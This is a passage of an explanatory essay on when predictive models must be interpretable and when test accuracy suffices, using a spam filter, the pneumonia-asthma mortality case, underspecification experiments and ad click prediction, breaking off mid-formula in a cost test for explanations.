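# When a predictive model must explain itself and when accuracy is enough

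## What prediction, accuracy and interpretability mean

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something its user does not yet know, such as whether an email is spam, whether a borrower will repay, or whether two aircraft are on course to collide. In machine learning, a training procedure, rather than a developer, derives the rule for making these estimates from past cases with known answers. The rule may be short enough to read, or it may involve millions of multiplications, and then even its developers may be unable to explain why a particular case got a particular answer. Researchers call such a model a black box, and also use the term for a model whose owner keeps the calculation secret.

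Hardly anyone minds that an advertising system gives no reason for showing one advertisement rather than another. But when a bank turns down a loan, or a court detains a defendant partly because of a risk score, people want a reason, even if the predictions have a good record of accuracy. Judging whether this difference is justified requires fairly exact definitions of "accuracy" and "interpretability". A spam filter is enough to explain most of what these terms mean.

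### Training and testing a spam filter

Statistics courses often use a collection of 4,601 emails as a teaching example. A homework sheet from Carnegie Mellon University describes a table with one row per email, 57 columns of features (measured facts about the message), and a final column that records whether the message was spam. Most of the features are the relative frequencies of common words and punctuation marks.

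A toy filter can make do with two of them. Let x₁ be the percentage of a message's words that are "free", and x₂ the percentage that are "george". The filter computes a score,

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and converts it into a probability that the message is spam,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Statisticians call this logistic regression. Training means choosing the three numbers b, w₁ and w₂. Suppose they are −1, 2 and −3. A message in which "free" makes up 1.5% of the words and "george" never appears then has a score of 2 and a spam probability of about 0.88.

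The training procedure chooses the numbers using a measure of how wrong each prediction is, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The loss for the message above is about 0.13 if it is spam and 2.13 if it is genuine. Confident mistakes therefore produce a much larger loss than hesitant ones. The procedure averages the loss over all the training emails and adjusts the numbers, typically in small steps, to reduce that average. A large neural network trains on the same principle, with vastly more numbers to adjust.

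A low loss on the training emails doesn't show that a filter will work on new mail, because a flexible enough model can fit quirks of those particular messages. Developers therefore hold some data back. In an example from University of Oxford lecture notes, the spam emails are split at random into two halves, the filter is fitted on one half, and its predictions are compared on both. According to the notes, error on the unseen half is generally larger, because fitting partly captures noise, and it is a much better guide to how the filter will do on future mail. A model's test accuracy is the share of held-back cases it predicts correctly.

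The accuracy figure needs careful reading even in this simple setting. In the Carnegie Mellon sheet, students begin with a "constant classifier" that gives every email the same answer. If 60 of every 100 messages are genuine, a filter that lets everything through is 60% accurate. The Oxford notes set the cut-off for spam at a probability of 0.95, so the message scored at 0.88 would reach the inbox. A high cut-off protects genuine mail but lets more spam through. Test accuracy counts the two mistakes equally, even though losing a genuine message, such as a job offer, can do more harm than receiving spam.

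This scoring doesn't require looking inside the filter. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the common evaluation metrics need only the predictions and the true answers, so they apply to every model trained on labelled cases. A developer can therefore compare the two-word filter with a neural network on equal terms. But a good test score doesn't show that a filter will work elsewhere. The documentation of the *spam* data set explains that the genuine messages came from filed work and personal email, which is why the word "george" and the area code "650" are such good clues. The held-back messages come from the same files, so a filter that relies heavily on "george" passes the test, even though the word may be useless as a clue in another office. Researchers use the term distribution shift for such a change between the data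 used to train and test a model and the data it handles in use. Anyone who could read the filter's weights would have quickly noticed its reliance on "george".

### What it means to interpret a model

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms people can understand, though they concede that explanation itself is hard to define formally. Interpretability is a matter of degree, and a model has more of it the better a person can understand how it works or why it gave an output. In a conference tutorial the same year, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) said that nobody can understand every part of a model for every data point, and that the aim is to know enough for the task at hand.

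Researchers still use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently, though the distinctions behind the words are more stable. *GFGE* (2026) applies "interpretability" to a model's structures and mechanisms and "explainability" to the account someone can give of a single result for a particular audience. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) ties interpretability to insight into the data and explainability to insight into the model. According to *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), a model can easily be interpretable without being explainable, but the reverse generally does not occur. A vendor that calls its model "explainable" therefore says very little until it specifies what a person can understand about the model, and for what purpose.

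One of them concerns where the understanding comes from. The two-word filter is an inherently interpretable model because its form is simple enough for a person to follow the calculation. The textbook author Christoph Molnar lists linear and logistic regression, decision trees and if-then rules among the basic types. In *Methods Overview*, he describes the training algorithm as searching only among models with a readable form.

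Lipton argues that linear models and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. He asks whether a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and separately whether each part of it has an intuitive meaning. The toy filter does well on both tests. In a filter with 50,000 word weights, each weight would still have a meaning, but no one could take in the whole calculation. A deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a weight with a clear meaning can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

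The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. Many such methods treat the model as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs. For example, an analyst can measure how much a filter depends on "george" by shuffling that column's values among the emails, running the trained filter again and measuring how much the error rises. Molnar's book calls this permutation feature importance. Another method, LIME, fits a small, readable model to the black box's outputs for inputs close to a single case.

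The readable weights in that second method belong to the stand-in, which may misrepresent the original model. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish predictive accuracy, which is measured on test data, from descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures the relationships a model has learned. An inherently interpretable model has high descriptive accuracy almost automatically, but its restricted form can reduce predictive accuracy on complicated data. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, notes that this trade-off may not exist on many data sets. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges developers to build inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

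The other distinction is whether someone wants a whole model or a single decision explained. Doshi-Velez and Kim call interpretability global when it means knowing the patterns a model follows in general, and local when it means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of one loan application. A model can be good for one and poor for the other. Kim's tutorial demonstrated this with decision trees of growing size. The audience had to follow an input down the branches and clap, stomp or raise a hand according to where it ended up. Following one path through even the largest tree takes only a few yes-or-no answers. Kim then asked whether anyone could state the tree's overall logic or guess which feature mattered most, which is much harder.

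The two distinctions cut across each other, as the spam filter shows:

| | Explaining the whole model | Explaining one output |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently interpretable model | Read the weights: "free" raises the score, "george" lowers it | Add up the score for this message: −1 from the constant, +3 from "free", 0 from "george" |
| Post-hoc explanation | Shuffle one word's frequencies across all emails and measure the rise in error | Search for the smallest change to this message that would reverse the answer |

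The rows overlap somewhat. Most people know Shapley values as a post-hoc method for black boxes, but Molnar points out that an analyst can also get them from a linear model by multiplying each weight by the feature's value and subtracting the average of that product over the data.

### The claim that some models need no explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that "not all ML systems require interpretability", and gave ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. A system needs no explanation, they said, if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if the problem is so well studied and validated in real applications that people trust the system's decision even though the system is imperfect. In other cases, they argued, the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, which means that the task as written down for the model differs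 from the task people want done, and the effect of that difference has not been quantified.

The passage is only a few lines long and gives no data on any of the three systems, but it has become a standard reference for the view that accuracy is sometimes enough. Its two grounds are joined by "or", so each is meant to be sufficient alone, and the examples do not all rely on the same one. Ad serving is exempt because its errors are minor. A badly chosen advertisement usually wastes only a moment of the viewer's attention, so even an advertising model with almost no record could qualify. An error in collision avoidance may kill everyone on board two aircraft, so its exemption depends on testing. Postal sorting can plausibly qualify on both grounds, because a misrouted letter arrives late and the machines have been in use for years.

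A good test score alone doesn't justify using a model without an explanation. The model must also have been validated in real applications, and the spam filter that gives weight to "george" would not have been, however well it did on held-out mail from the same office.

Later restatements have blurred the separate grounds for exemption. The 2020 survey exempts problems that are well known "and" lack strong consequences, with mail sorting and film recommendation as its examples. Both examples meet both conditions, so it is easy to miss that "and" has replaced "or". But requiring both would remove the exemption from collision avoidance, where errors have serious consequences, and from the new advertising model, which nobody has tested for long. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) does list the grounds separately, but it first presents postal sorters and collision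 avoidance as exempt because they compute their output without human intervention. Doshi-Velez and Kim did mention that feature of their examples, but it can hardly be a ground for exemption, because a model that refuses loans can also run without human intervention, and the refused applicant then has, if anything, more reason to ask for an explanation.

The 2017 tutorial added cases in which an explanation would help people game the system. *Importance of Interpretability*, a chapter in an earlier edition of Molnar's book, gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that having more than two credit cards lowers his score. He gives one up, then takes out another once the bank has approved the loan. His score improves, but he is no more likely to repay. This is a reason to withhold the explanation from applicants, though the bank's own auditors may still need it badly.

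That last point also applies to the original examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, objects that the need for an explanation depends on who would receive it. The public may not care how a post office reads addresses, but engineers may need explanations to debug the sorting system or find security risks in it, and an aviation company must stay in control of every situation its collision avoidance system might meet. The objection narrows the 2017 claim without refuting it. The exemption cannot cover everyone who deals with the system, for every purpose, but passengers can reasonably rely on a system they do not understand. *Trust in AI* (2022) uses aircraft collision systems to argue that people can trust black boxes.

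The 2017 grounds raise two questions about any model: what harm an error would do, and to whom; and what testing has shown, under which conditions. Answering these is not enough in the cases Molnar describes in *Goals of Interpretability*. Researchers who predicted almond yields from fertiliser use wanted to know how fertiliser affected the predicted yield, which an accurate forecast alone would not have shown them. A person refused a loan is a decision subject, someone about whom others make a model-assisted decision, and needs some justification to contest the refusal, even if the model's prediction was correct. Whether a model must explain itself therefore also depends on what people want to learn from it and what the person affected by its output is owed.

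## Why a correct prediction may solve only part of a task

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, a gap between the task specified for a model and the task people want done. A hiring model can illustrate the steps of their argument, some of which are stronger than others.

Suppose an employer trains a model to predict the performance rating that each applicant would get after a year in the job. The employer also wants to hire lawfully and ethically, but the training objective includes neither aim. Neither affects the test score, which depends only on how close the predicted ratings come to the real ones. A model that relies on relevant experience can therefore get the same score as one that relies on a stand-in for the applicant's sex. Someone who can see what each model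 relies on might notice the difference.

Training follows a written objective almost by definition, but whether that objective leaves out anything important is a factual question whose answer depends on the task. A postal sorter's objective, reading the code on the envelope, is close to everything the post office wants from it. The claim about the test score holds for any score computed on held-back cases, though developers can also run other tests, including trials in real use. The last step is the weakest, because it claims only that an explanation can help. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanation as one way among others to make the effects of such gaps visible. The argument therefore gives developers a reason to look for gaps wherever the objective leaves out something that matters. It is a reason to use explanations in particular only if people reading them find gaps that other checks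 would miss or find too late.

Lipton argues that people ask for interpretations because a model's formal objective, predictive performance on a test set, doesn't match the real consequences of using it. If predictions and true answers told people everything they cared about, they would have no reason to ask. Some aims, such as ethics and legality, are hard to express as a number for a computer to maximise. In other cases, conditions change once the model is in use, sometimes because people act on its output. A police force that sends officers wherever a model forecasts crime may trust the forecasts but still worry that it is over-policing some neighbourhoods and so perpetuating a cycle of incarceration. Lipton claims less than Doshi-Velez and Kim, since he explains why people want interpretations without showing that the ones they get meet that need.

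### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Incompleteness is different from ordinary uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate the difference with a system that estimates a missile's location by combining several sources of data. The estimate is uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason about it formally.

Suppose two radars track a missile, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 100 metres each. The average of their readings then has a standard deviation of 100/√2, or about 71 metres, and a commander can plan around that figure. If the installers aligned both radars to a map that was wrong by 300 metres, the calculation would still give 71 metres. More readings would reduce that figure but wouldn't correct the 300-metre error. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the radar noise produces a quantified variance and the faulty map produces an unquantified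 bias.

A developer can address uncertainty by collecting more data or by reporting a probability instead of a single answer. Neither step helps with an error that the calculation doesn't account for, and more data from the same source can make people more confident in a wrong figure.

### Five kinds of gap

Scientific understanding is one of five scenarios that Doshi-Velez and Kim give of incomplete tasks. Its aim is knowledge, which nobody can fully define. In Lipton's example, medical researchers who follow patients over time may want to find possible causes of disease, such as smoking for cancer, but the model is trained only to reduce error, which it might do through correlations alone.

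A correct prediction may also solve only part of a task when safety is at stake. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a semi-autonomous car might fail, so they cannot test them all. Fairness raises a similar difficulty. A lender may want a fair model for approving loans but have an idea of fairness too abstract to encode, and a lender that does encode protections for particular groups may still overlook a bias that nobody considered. For example, word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers derived from large bodies of text, contained a gender bias that developers had not intended and that became apparent only afterwards.

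In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scenario of mismatched objectives, for example, a clinical system optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Their last scenario is a trade-off between aims that are each well defined, such as privacy and non-discrimination. A lender that never records applicants' ethnicity protects their privacy but lacks the data to check whether it treats ethnic groups equally.

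Some of these scenarios make a stronger case for explanation than others. Once someone has pointed out that patients may stop taking their pills, a developer can measure how many do and add that to the objective. The lender knows both of its aims but still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and an explanation of the model's calculation won't settle that. The car and the unforeseen bias are harder cases because the trouble may come from something no one anticipated.

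### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known example of such a gap comes from an American project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains why the project rejected its most accurate models. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist, had worked on the original studies.

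In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. Each record held 46 facts from the start of the stay, including age, asthma, breathing rate and blood test results, and showed whether the patient died in hospital. The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom 11% died. Their main measure, chosen to suit the intended use, was the error rate among the patients each model rated most likely to survive, meaning the share of them who died. When the models selected about 30% of the patients, every model's error rate was below 1.5%. For selections of between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

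All 14,199 patients were hospital inpatients, so the records had no examples of how such patients fare at home, which is what a hospital would most need to know before sending one there.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used a smaller group of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. It compared 11 models that predicted a broader set of bad outcomes: death within 30 days, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had a bad outcome above a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The best model, a neural network, reached 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression.

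Caruana and colleagues cite the same scores, rounded to 0.86 for the neural networks and 0.77 for logistic regression, to show how far the networks were ahead. The comparison overstates how much accuracy was lost by using a readable model. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when the researchers trained it on 1,200 patients and dropped to 0.774 only with the full 1,601, possibly because of how they chose its variables. A rule-based model scored 0.851 on the same test, and the difference between it and the network was not statistically significant. On the larger set of inpatients, Caruana and colleagues found that the network led logistic regression by only about 0.02.

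A rule-based model also revealed the problem. One rule it derived from the data gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls taking the rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor. They thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals had probably admitted most of these patients immediately.

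The 2015 paper states more definitely that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and that the treatment was effective enough to bring their risk below the average. The doctors' "probably" still matters, because their account was a clinical judgement and not a measured effect. Caruana (2017), in the slides *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If so, a change in hospital policy would remove the part of their advantage due to intensive care, but they would still benefit from coming in early.

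A little probability shows why the prediction could be correct and still be dangerous. Let c stand for the kind of care a patient receives. The death rate that a model estimates from the records is

P(death | asthma) = Σ P(c | asthma) × P(death | asthma, c),

where the sum runs over the kinds of care. This is an average, weighted by how often doctors chose each kind in the past. A hospital deciding whether to send someone home needs a different number, the risk that this patient would run at home. Suppose, with invented figures, that every patient with asthma has so far gone to intensive care, where 5% die, and that 30% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is right about these patients as a group. Since the average death rate is 11%, it also ranks them among the safest. A hospital that acts on the ranking sends them home, and the death rate rises to 30%.

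The test set could not have exposed the error, because its patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same kind of care. Records of another 100,000 inpatients would have made the estimate for asthma more precise but would not have corrected it.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that their 2005 study depends on this point. At the cut-off they chose, their network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those 394 had a bad outcome. Doctors had treated only 280 of the 686 at home, so at least 114 of the network's 394 had received hospital care. The researchers assumed that these patients would have done just as well without it, and on that basis estimated a national saving of about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. They argued that the assumption is easier to accept for patients at very low risk. The asthma rule is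 a problem for this argument, since a patient's recorded risk may be low because of the care. Their better support was a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model had reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. Acting on such predictions therefore isn't always dangerous, at least where doctors see the output and can weigh it against what they know.

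The project team went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but its developers could correct it by changing one weight. They could have corrected the neural network too, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but according to Caruana and colleagues, the team rejected it because nobody could tell what else in it needed correcting. Their hypothetical example was pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment for pneumonia and so appear to be at low risk.

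The team found the asthma problem without explaining the neural network. They read a simpler, rule-based model trained on similar records and inferred that the network must have the same fault. Training a readable model alongside the black box and studying that might therefore be a less restrictive policy than using only readable models. But it would catch only the patterns that both models share, and the team worried that a more accurate network might contain patterns the rules had missed.

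Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 inpatients with a kind of model that makes the choice less painful. It computes a patient's risk as

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where each fⱼ is a curve that converts one feature, such as age, into a risk score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Doctors can look at every curve as a graph and every pair as a coloured map. With ten pairs, the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, and the authors could delete it or redraw it by hand.

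Whether the asthma curve is a fault depends on who uses the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer needs to predict what will happen to patients under the care they will get anyway, and the lower predicted risk for patients with asthma is correct for that purpose.

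### Equal scores and different behaviour

Any model trained to predict those inpatient deaths as accurately as possible would tend to pick up the asthma pattern, because the records do contain it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different failure, in which the training data don't determine which of many models is right. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data. Chance details of the training run then determine which one the developer gets.

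One of their examples is simple enough to work by hand. A standard epidemic model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D, the average number of days for which someone stays infectious. The number of infected people, I, changes according to

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D,

where S is the number of people still susceptible and N is the whole population. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine that difference and nothing more. With β = 0.3 and D = 5 the rate is 0.1 a day, and it is also 0.1 with β = 0.15 and D = 20. Both versions fit the early data equally well. At the peak, however, about 6% of the population is infected at once in the five-day version and about 30% in the twenty-day version. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values whose predicted peaks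 differed by orders of magnitude.

They then looked for the same effect in large neural networks. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network at the time for recognising objects in photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They tested the copies on ordinary images from the same source as the training images, and on ImageNet-C, an existing benchmark made of the same test images degraded by flaws such as pixelation or simulated snow.

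| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

The drop in average accuracy was already familiar. The new finding, shown in the last column, was that networks with nearly identical accuracy on ordinary images differed far more on pixelated ones. A network's rank on the ordinary test also did not reliably predict its rank on the degraded images. A larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test and did much better on the degraded images, but its copies still varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images. Both networks date from 2020, so the figures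 establish that the effect occurs but give little indication of its size in current systems.

The differences can also matter ethically. In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers also measured how closely each version's preference for matching "she" or "he" with a profession tracked the actual share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have left the extent of gender stereotyping more or less to chance.

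Underspecification strengthens the claim that a test score can leave out what matters, but it gives less support to the claim that explanation is the remedy. An epidemiologist who sees that a fitted model has D = 20 can reject it if patients are known to recover in five days, and real forecasters use such outside knowledge. In other cases, reading the model is not enough. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants, with one weight per variant. Each model used a different selection from groups of variants that people almost always inherit together. The models did about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their accuracy varied much more on other participants and was only weakly correlated between the two groups (0.135). An analyst could read every weight in all 1,000 models and still not know which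 variants affect eye pressure.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, each designed around a specific requirement of the intended use. They ran one on ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, using pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on those pictures than on the standard test, which would matter to a clinic about to buy that type of camera.

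### Gaps that someone has thought of, and the others

If developers can write a test for whatever they care about, they may not need explanations as well. The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a general case against interpretability along these lines. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede part of it, saying that researchers have defined fairness and privacy formally and made rigorous progress on both without needing interpretability. One formal measure of fairness requires a lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group, which an auditor can check by counting, without understanding the model. A common measure of privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of any result, can also be checked without understanding the model.

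The asthma problem was just as easy to handle once the doctors knew about it, but detecting it requires the right test. An auditor who compared the model's accuracy for patients with and without asthma would have found nothing wrong, since it predicted the recorded deaths of both groups well. A better test switches asthma from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record and checks whether the predicted risk falls. It works on a black box, and an auditor could run it on every yes-or-no feature and show the results to a doctor. Those results would be very close to a post-hoc explanation, which makes it hard to distinguish testing a model from explaining it. However, a dangerous pattern may appear only in a combination of features, and the 46 features form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 sets of three, too many for a doctor to review.

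A formal measure or a targeted test covers only problems that someone has already thought of. A lender can equalise approval rates between the groups it has listed and still treat an unlisted group badly. The value of explanations therefore depends a good deal on how often people who read them find a problem that nobody was looking for.

The pneumonia case shows that this can happen, but not how often. It became famous because it was a success, and nobody has counted the comparable projects in which people studied a readable model and missed something. Even in this case, the researchers of the 1990s had readable models and doctors to consult, yet did not recognise that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues found both patterns when they examined their graphs in 2015. They only suspected that early or aggressive treatment was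 responsible, and called for further investigation. Caruana's 2022 slides also list heart disease and an obstructed airway.

Other oddities in the graphs were harder to interpret. Predicted risk jumped slightly at age 67 and again at 86. The paper suggests that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but it does not rule out that the later jump was an artefact of the model. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape because the data set recorded every rate between 40 and 120 as zero, meaning normal. Graphs like these can reveal patterns that need explaining, but someone has to investigate further to find the cause.

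Success also depended on the rule being surprising. A layperson could see something odd in the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would not have seemed odd, and doctors might even have trusted it more because they could read it.

Other methods might also have found the asthma problem. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues wrote that researchers would need to validate such predictions carefully, preferably in randomised trials. A trial large enough to include many patients with asthma could have shown that treating them at home was dangerous, but only after some had been sent home.

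## When errors are cheap: the cost test and ad click prediction

An advertising company can test a new model on a few per cent of its users for a week and count the results, because the worst that happens to most of them is seeing a slightly less interesting advertisement. A similar trial would have been dangerous for pneumonia patients. This difference is the main reason people accept unexplained predictions in advertising. The reasoning amounts to a rough comparison of an explanation's benefits and drawbacks, which can also help check the other uses that researchers have called exempt from explanation.

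### How an auction uses predicted clicks

When someone searches for "flowers", the search engine first selects candidate advertisements whose advertisers chose matching keywords. Each advertiser has also named a bid, the most it will pay for a click. In most such auctions the advertiser pays nothing unless someone clicks, so a high bid is worth little on an advertisement that hardly anyone will click. The engine therefore has to predict the click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click. McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, give the typical ranking rule, which amounts to

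score = b × q,

where b is the bid and q is the predicted click-through rate. The score estimates the value of showing the advertisement once. Hummel and McAfee (2017), in *Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising*, give the example of a $2 bid competing with a $4 bid. The advertisement with the lower bid is the more valuable one if people are at least twice as likely to click on it.

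The scores also determine the price. Under a common rule, the winner pays for each click the smallest bid that would still have won, which is the runner-up's score divided by the winner's predicted click-through rate. The engine then records whether the user clicked and uses the result as a new training example. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) reports that Google's search advertising system had to make many billions of predictions a day and update its model quickly as new clicks came in.

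The spam filter only had to compare its probability with a cut-off, but an ad auction multiplies the probability by a sum of money, so the probability itself has to be accurate. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 2% probability happen about 2% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A simple check is to divide the predicted click-through rate by the observed one, as *GateSID* (2026) does for a shopping recommender. A ratio of 1.0 means the two rates match.

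Two advertisements with invented figures show how a miscalibrated estimate picks the wrong winner:

| | Bid per click | True click-through rate | True value of one showing | Predicted click-through rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | $2 | 1.00% | 2.0 cents | 1.00% | 2.0 cents |
| Advertisement B | $4 | 0.45% | 1.8 cents | 0.60% | 2.4 cents |

A should win, but the model overstates B's click-through rate by a third, so B wins, wasting 0.2 cents of value each time it is shown. If the model had overstated both rates by a third, A would still have come first, with a score of about 2.7 cents. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), a later account of Google's system, explains that estimates must be calibrated relative to one another to rank advertisements correctly. It adds that the absolute size of the estimates matters too, because advertising systems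 often have to decide whether to show any advertisement at all.

Many prediction errors cost nothing by this measure. Hummel and McAfee count a loss only when a wrong estimate changes the winner. Let b be an advertisement's bid, r its true click-through rate, q its predicted rate and t the highest competing score. The loss is the difference between br and t if t lies between br and bq, and zero otherwise. For B, br is 1.8 cents, bq is 2.4 cents and t is 2.0 cents, so the loss is 0.2 cents. A prediction of 6% for B would have been far less accurate but would have cost no more, because B would still have won. The loss used in training penalises the larger error much more heavily. Hummel and McAfee designed an alternative that follows the economic loss, but their simulations suggested that the gain in efficiency would probably be small.

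### Click models since 2013

Google's 2013 model was a logistic regression, like the two-word spam filter, but with billions of coefficients. A typical example had only hundreds of non-zero features, so an engineer could in principle have followed the sum for one advertisement. In some of Google's models, half of the distinct features appeared in only one of the billions of training examples.

By 2022 the company was using a neural network with billions of weights. It had trained on more than 100 billion examples and handled well over 100,000 requests a second. To show how precise its predictions had to be, Anil and colleagues give the example of a search for "yarn for sale", where the model might predict a click-through rate of 15.3% for one yarn shop and 10.4% for another. Almost any reason a person could give for showing the first shop would also apply to the second. The true rates also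 change over time, so the model has to keep learning them from clicks.

*X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent model that runs on an advertising system handling roughly 100,000 requests a second. Once a day, one network condenses up to 8,192 past events for each user into a small set of vectors. When a request arrives, a second network combines those vectors with the user's most recent actions and scores each candidate advertisement. The developers also trained the model to imitate a larger one, which reads the uncondensed history but would take too much computation to run on live requests. The smaller model kept about 72% of the larger one's improvement over the previous system.

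They then divided users at random and ran a seven-day test, with 6% of the traffic in each group. The new model increased clicks by 2.96%. It also increased the monetary value of conversions (purchases and other results that advertisers want) by 4.65% for the same advertising budget. A reverse test a month later confirmed the gains.

Other companies have built larger models. Meta (2026) describes an advertising model on the scale of a trillion parameters, launched on Instagram in late 2025. Despite its size, the model has to respond in less than a second. Meta reports that click-through rate rose 5% and conversions rose 3% for the users it targeted, but does not describe the comparison behind those figures.

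### Why accuracy is usually enough for advertising

Each of these changes made the model harder to understand, but the developers could accept that because they could measure the benefits. Several features of advertising make such measurements unusually informative.

Feedback on ads is plentiful and fast. Clicks are recorded quickly, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. McMahan and colleagues had their model predict each new example before training on it, so every example served as a test. This makes distribution shift visible in the daily figures. When Ploshkin and colleagues stopped updating their model's weights, its relative reduction in prediction loss compared with the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. They now retrain it every day on the latest three days of results.

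A live test also measures what happens when a company acts on a model's predictions, which the pneumonia records could not show. Engineers can run a randomised comparison of two advertising models without knowing why either model ranks one advertisement above another. They can also measure quick departures and later purchases. These matter because people sometimes click and then leave at once, so a model that maximises clicks may not maximise satisfaction.

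Nobody reviews the individual choices anyway. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that systems of this kind rank thousands of advertisements within milliseconds. Nobody could read an explanation of one ranking in time to change the result.

The feedback is incomplete because the system observes clicks only on the advertisements it shows. When it overestimates an advertisement's appeal, it shows the advertisement, records few clicks and corrects the estimate. An underestimate may persist, because the system may never show the advertisement and collect the data needed to correct it. McMahan and colleagues say that the system must therefore sometimes show advertisements it has little data on. Even then, a showing without a click is only weak evidence that the advertisement lacks appeal, since the user may not have noticed it.

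Recalibrating on the observed clicks can also go wrong. In an example from McMahan and Muralidharan, a model gives the same estimate to two advertisements with true click-through rates of 70% and 10% and bids of 4 and 2, respectively. The system shows every advertisement for which the bid times the estimate is at least 1. With an estimate of 0.7, both appear, and the average click-through rate is 40%. The engineers lower the estimate to 0.4, which removes the second advertisement, and the observed rate rises to 70%. They then raise the estimate back to 0.7, and the cycle repeats. More data doesn't help, because each correction changes which advertisements produce the data. McMahan and Muralidharan show that the problem disappears if, roughly, bids and searches carry no information about clicks beyond what the estimates already capture.

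### A cost test for explanations

Suppose that a model's decision is wrong with probability p and that each error loses L dollars. If an explanation lets someone correct a share d of the errors, it saves p × d × L per decision on average. Producing and reading it costs c. If the developers can explain decisions only by switching to a simpler model, and that model's error rate is higher by Δp, the switch costs a further Δp × L. Explaining each decision therefore pays when

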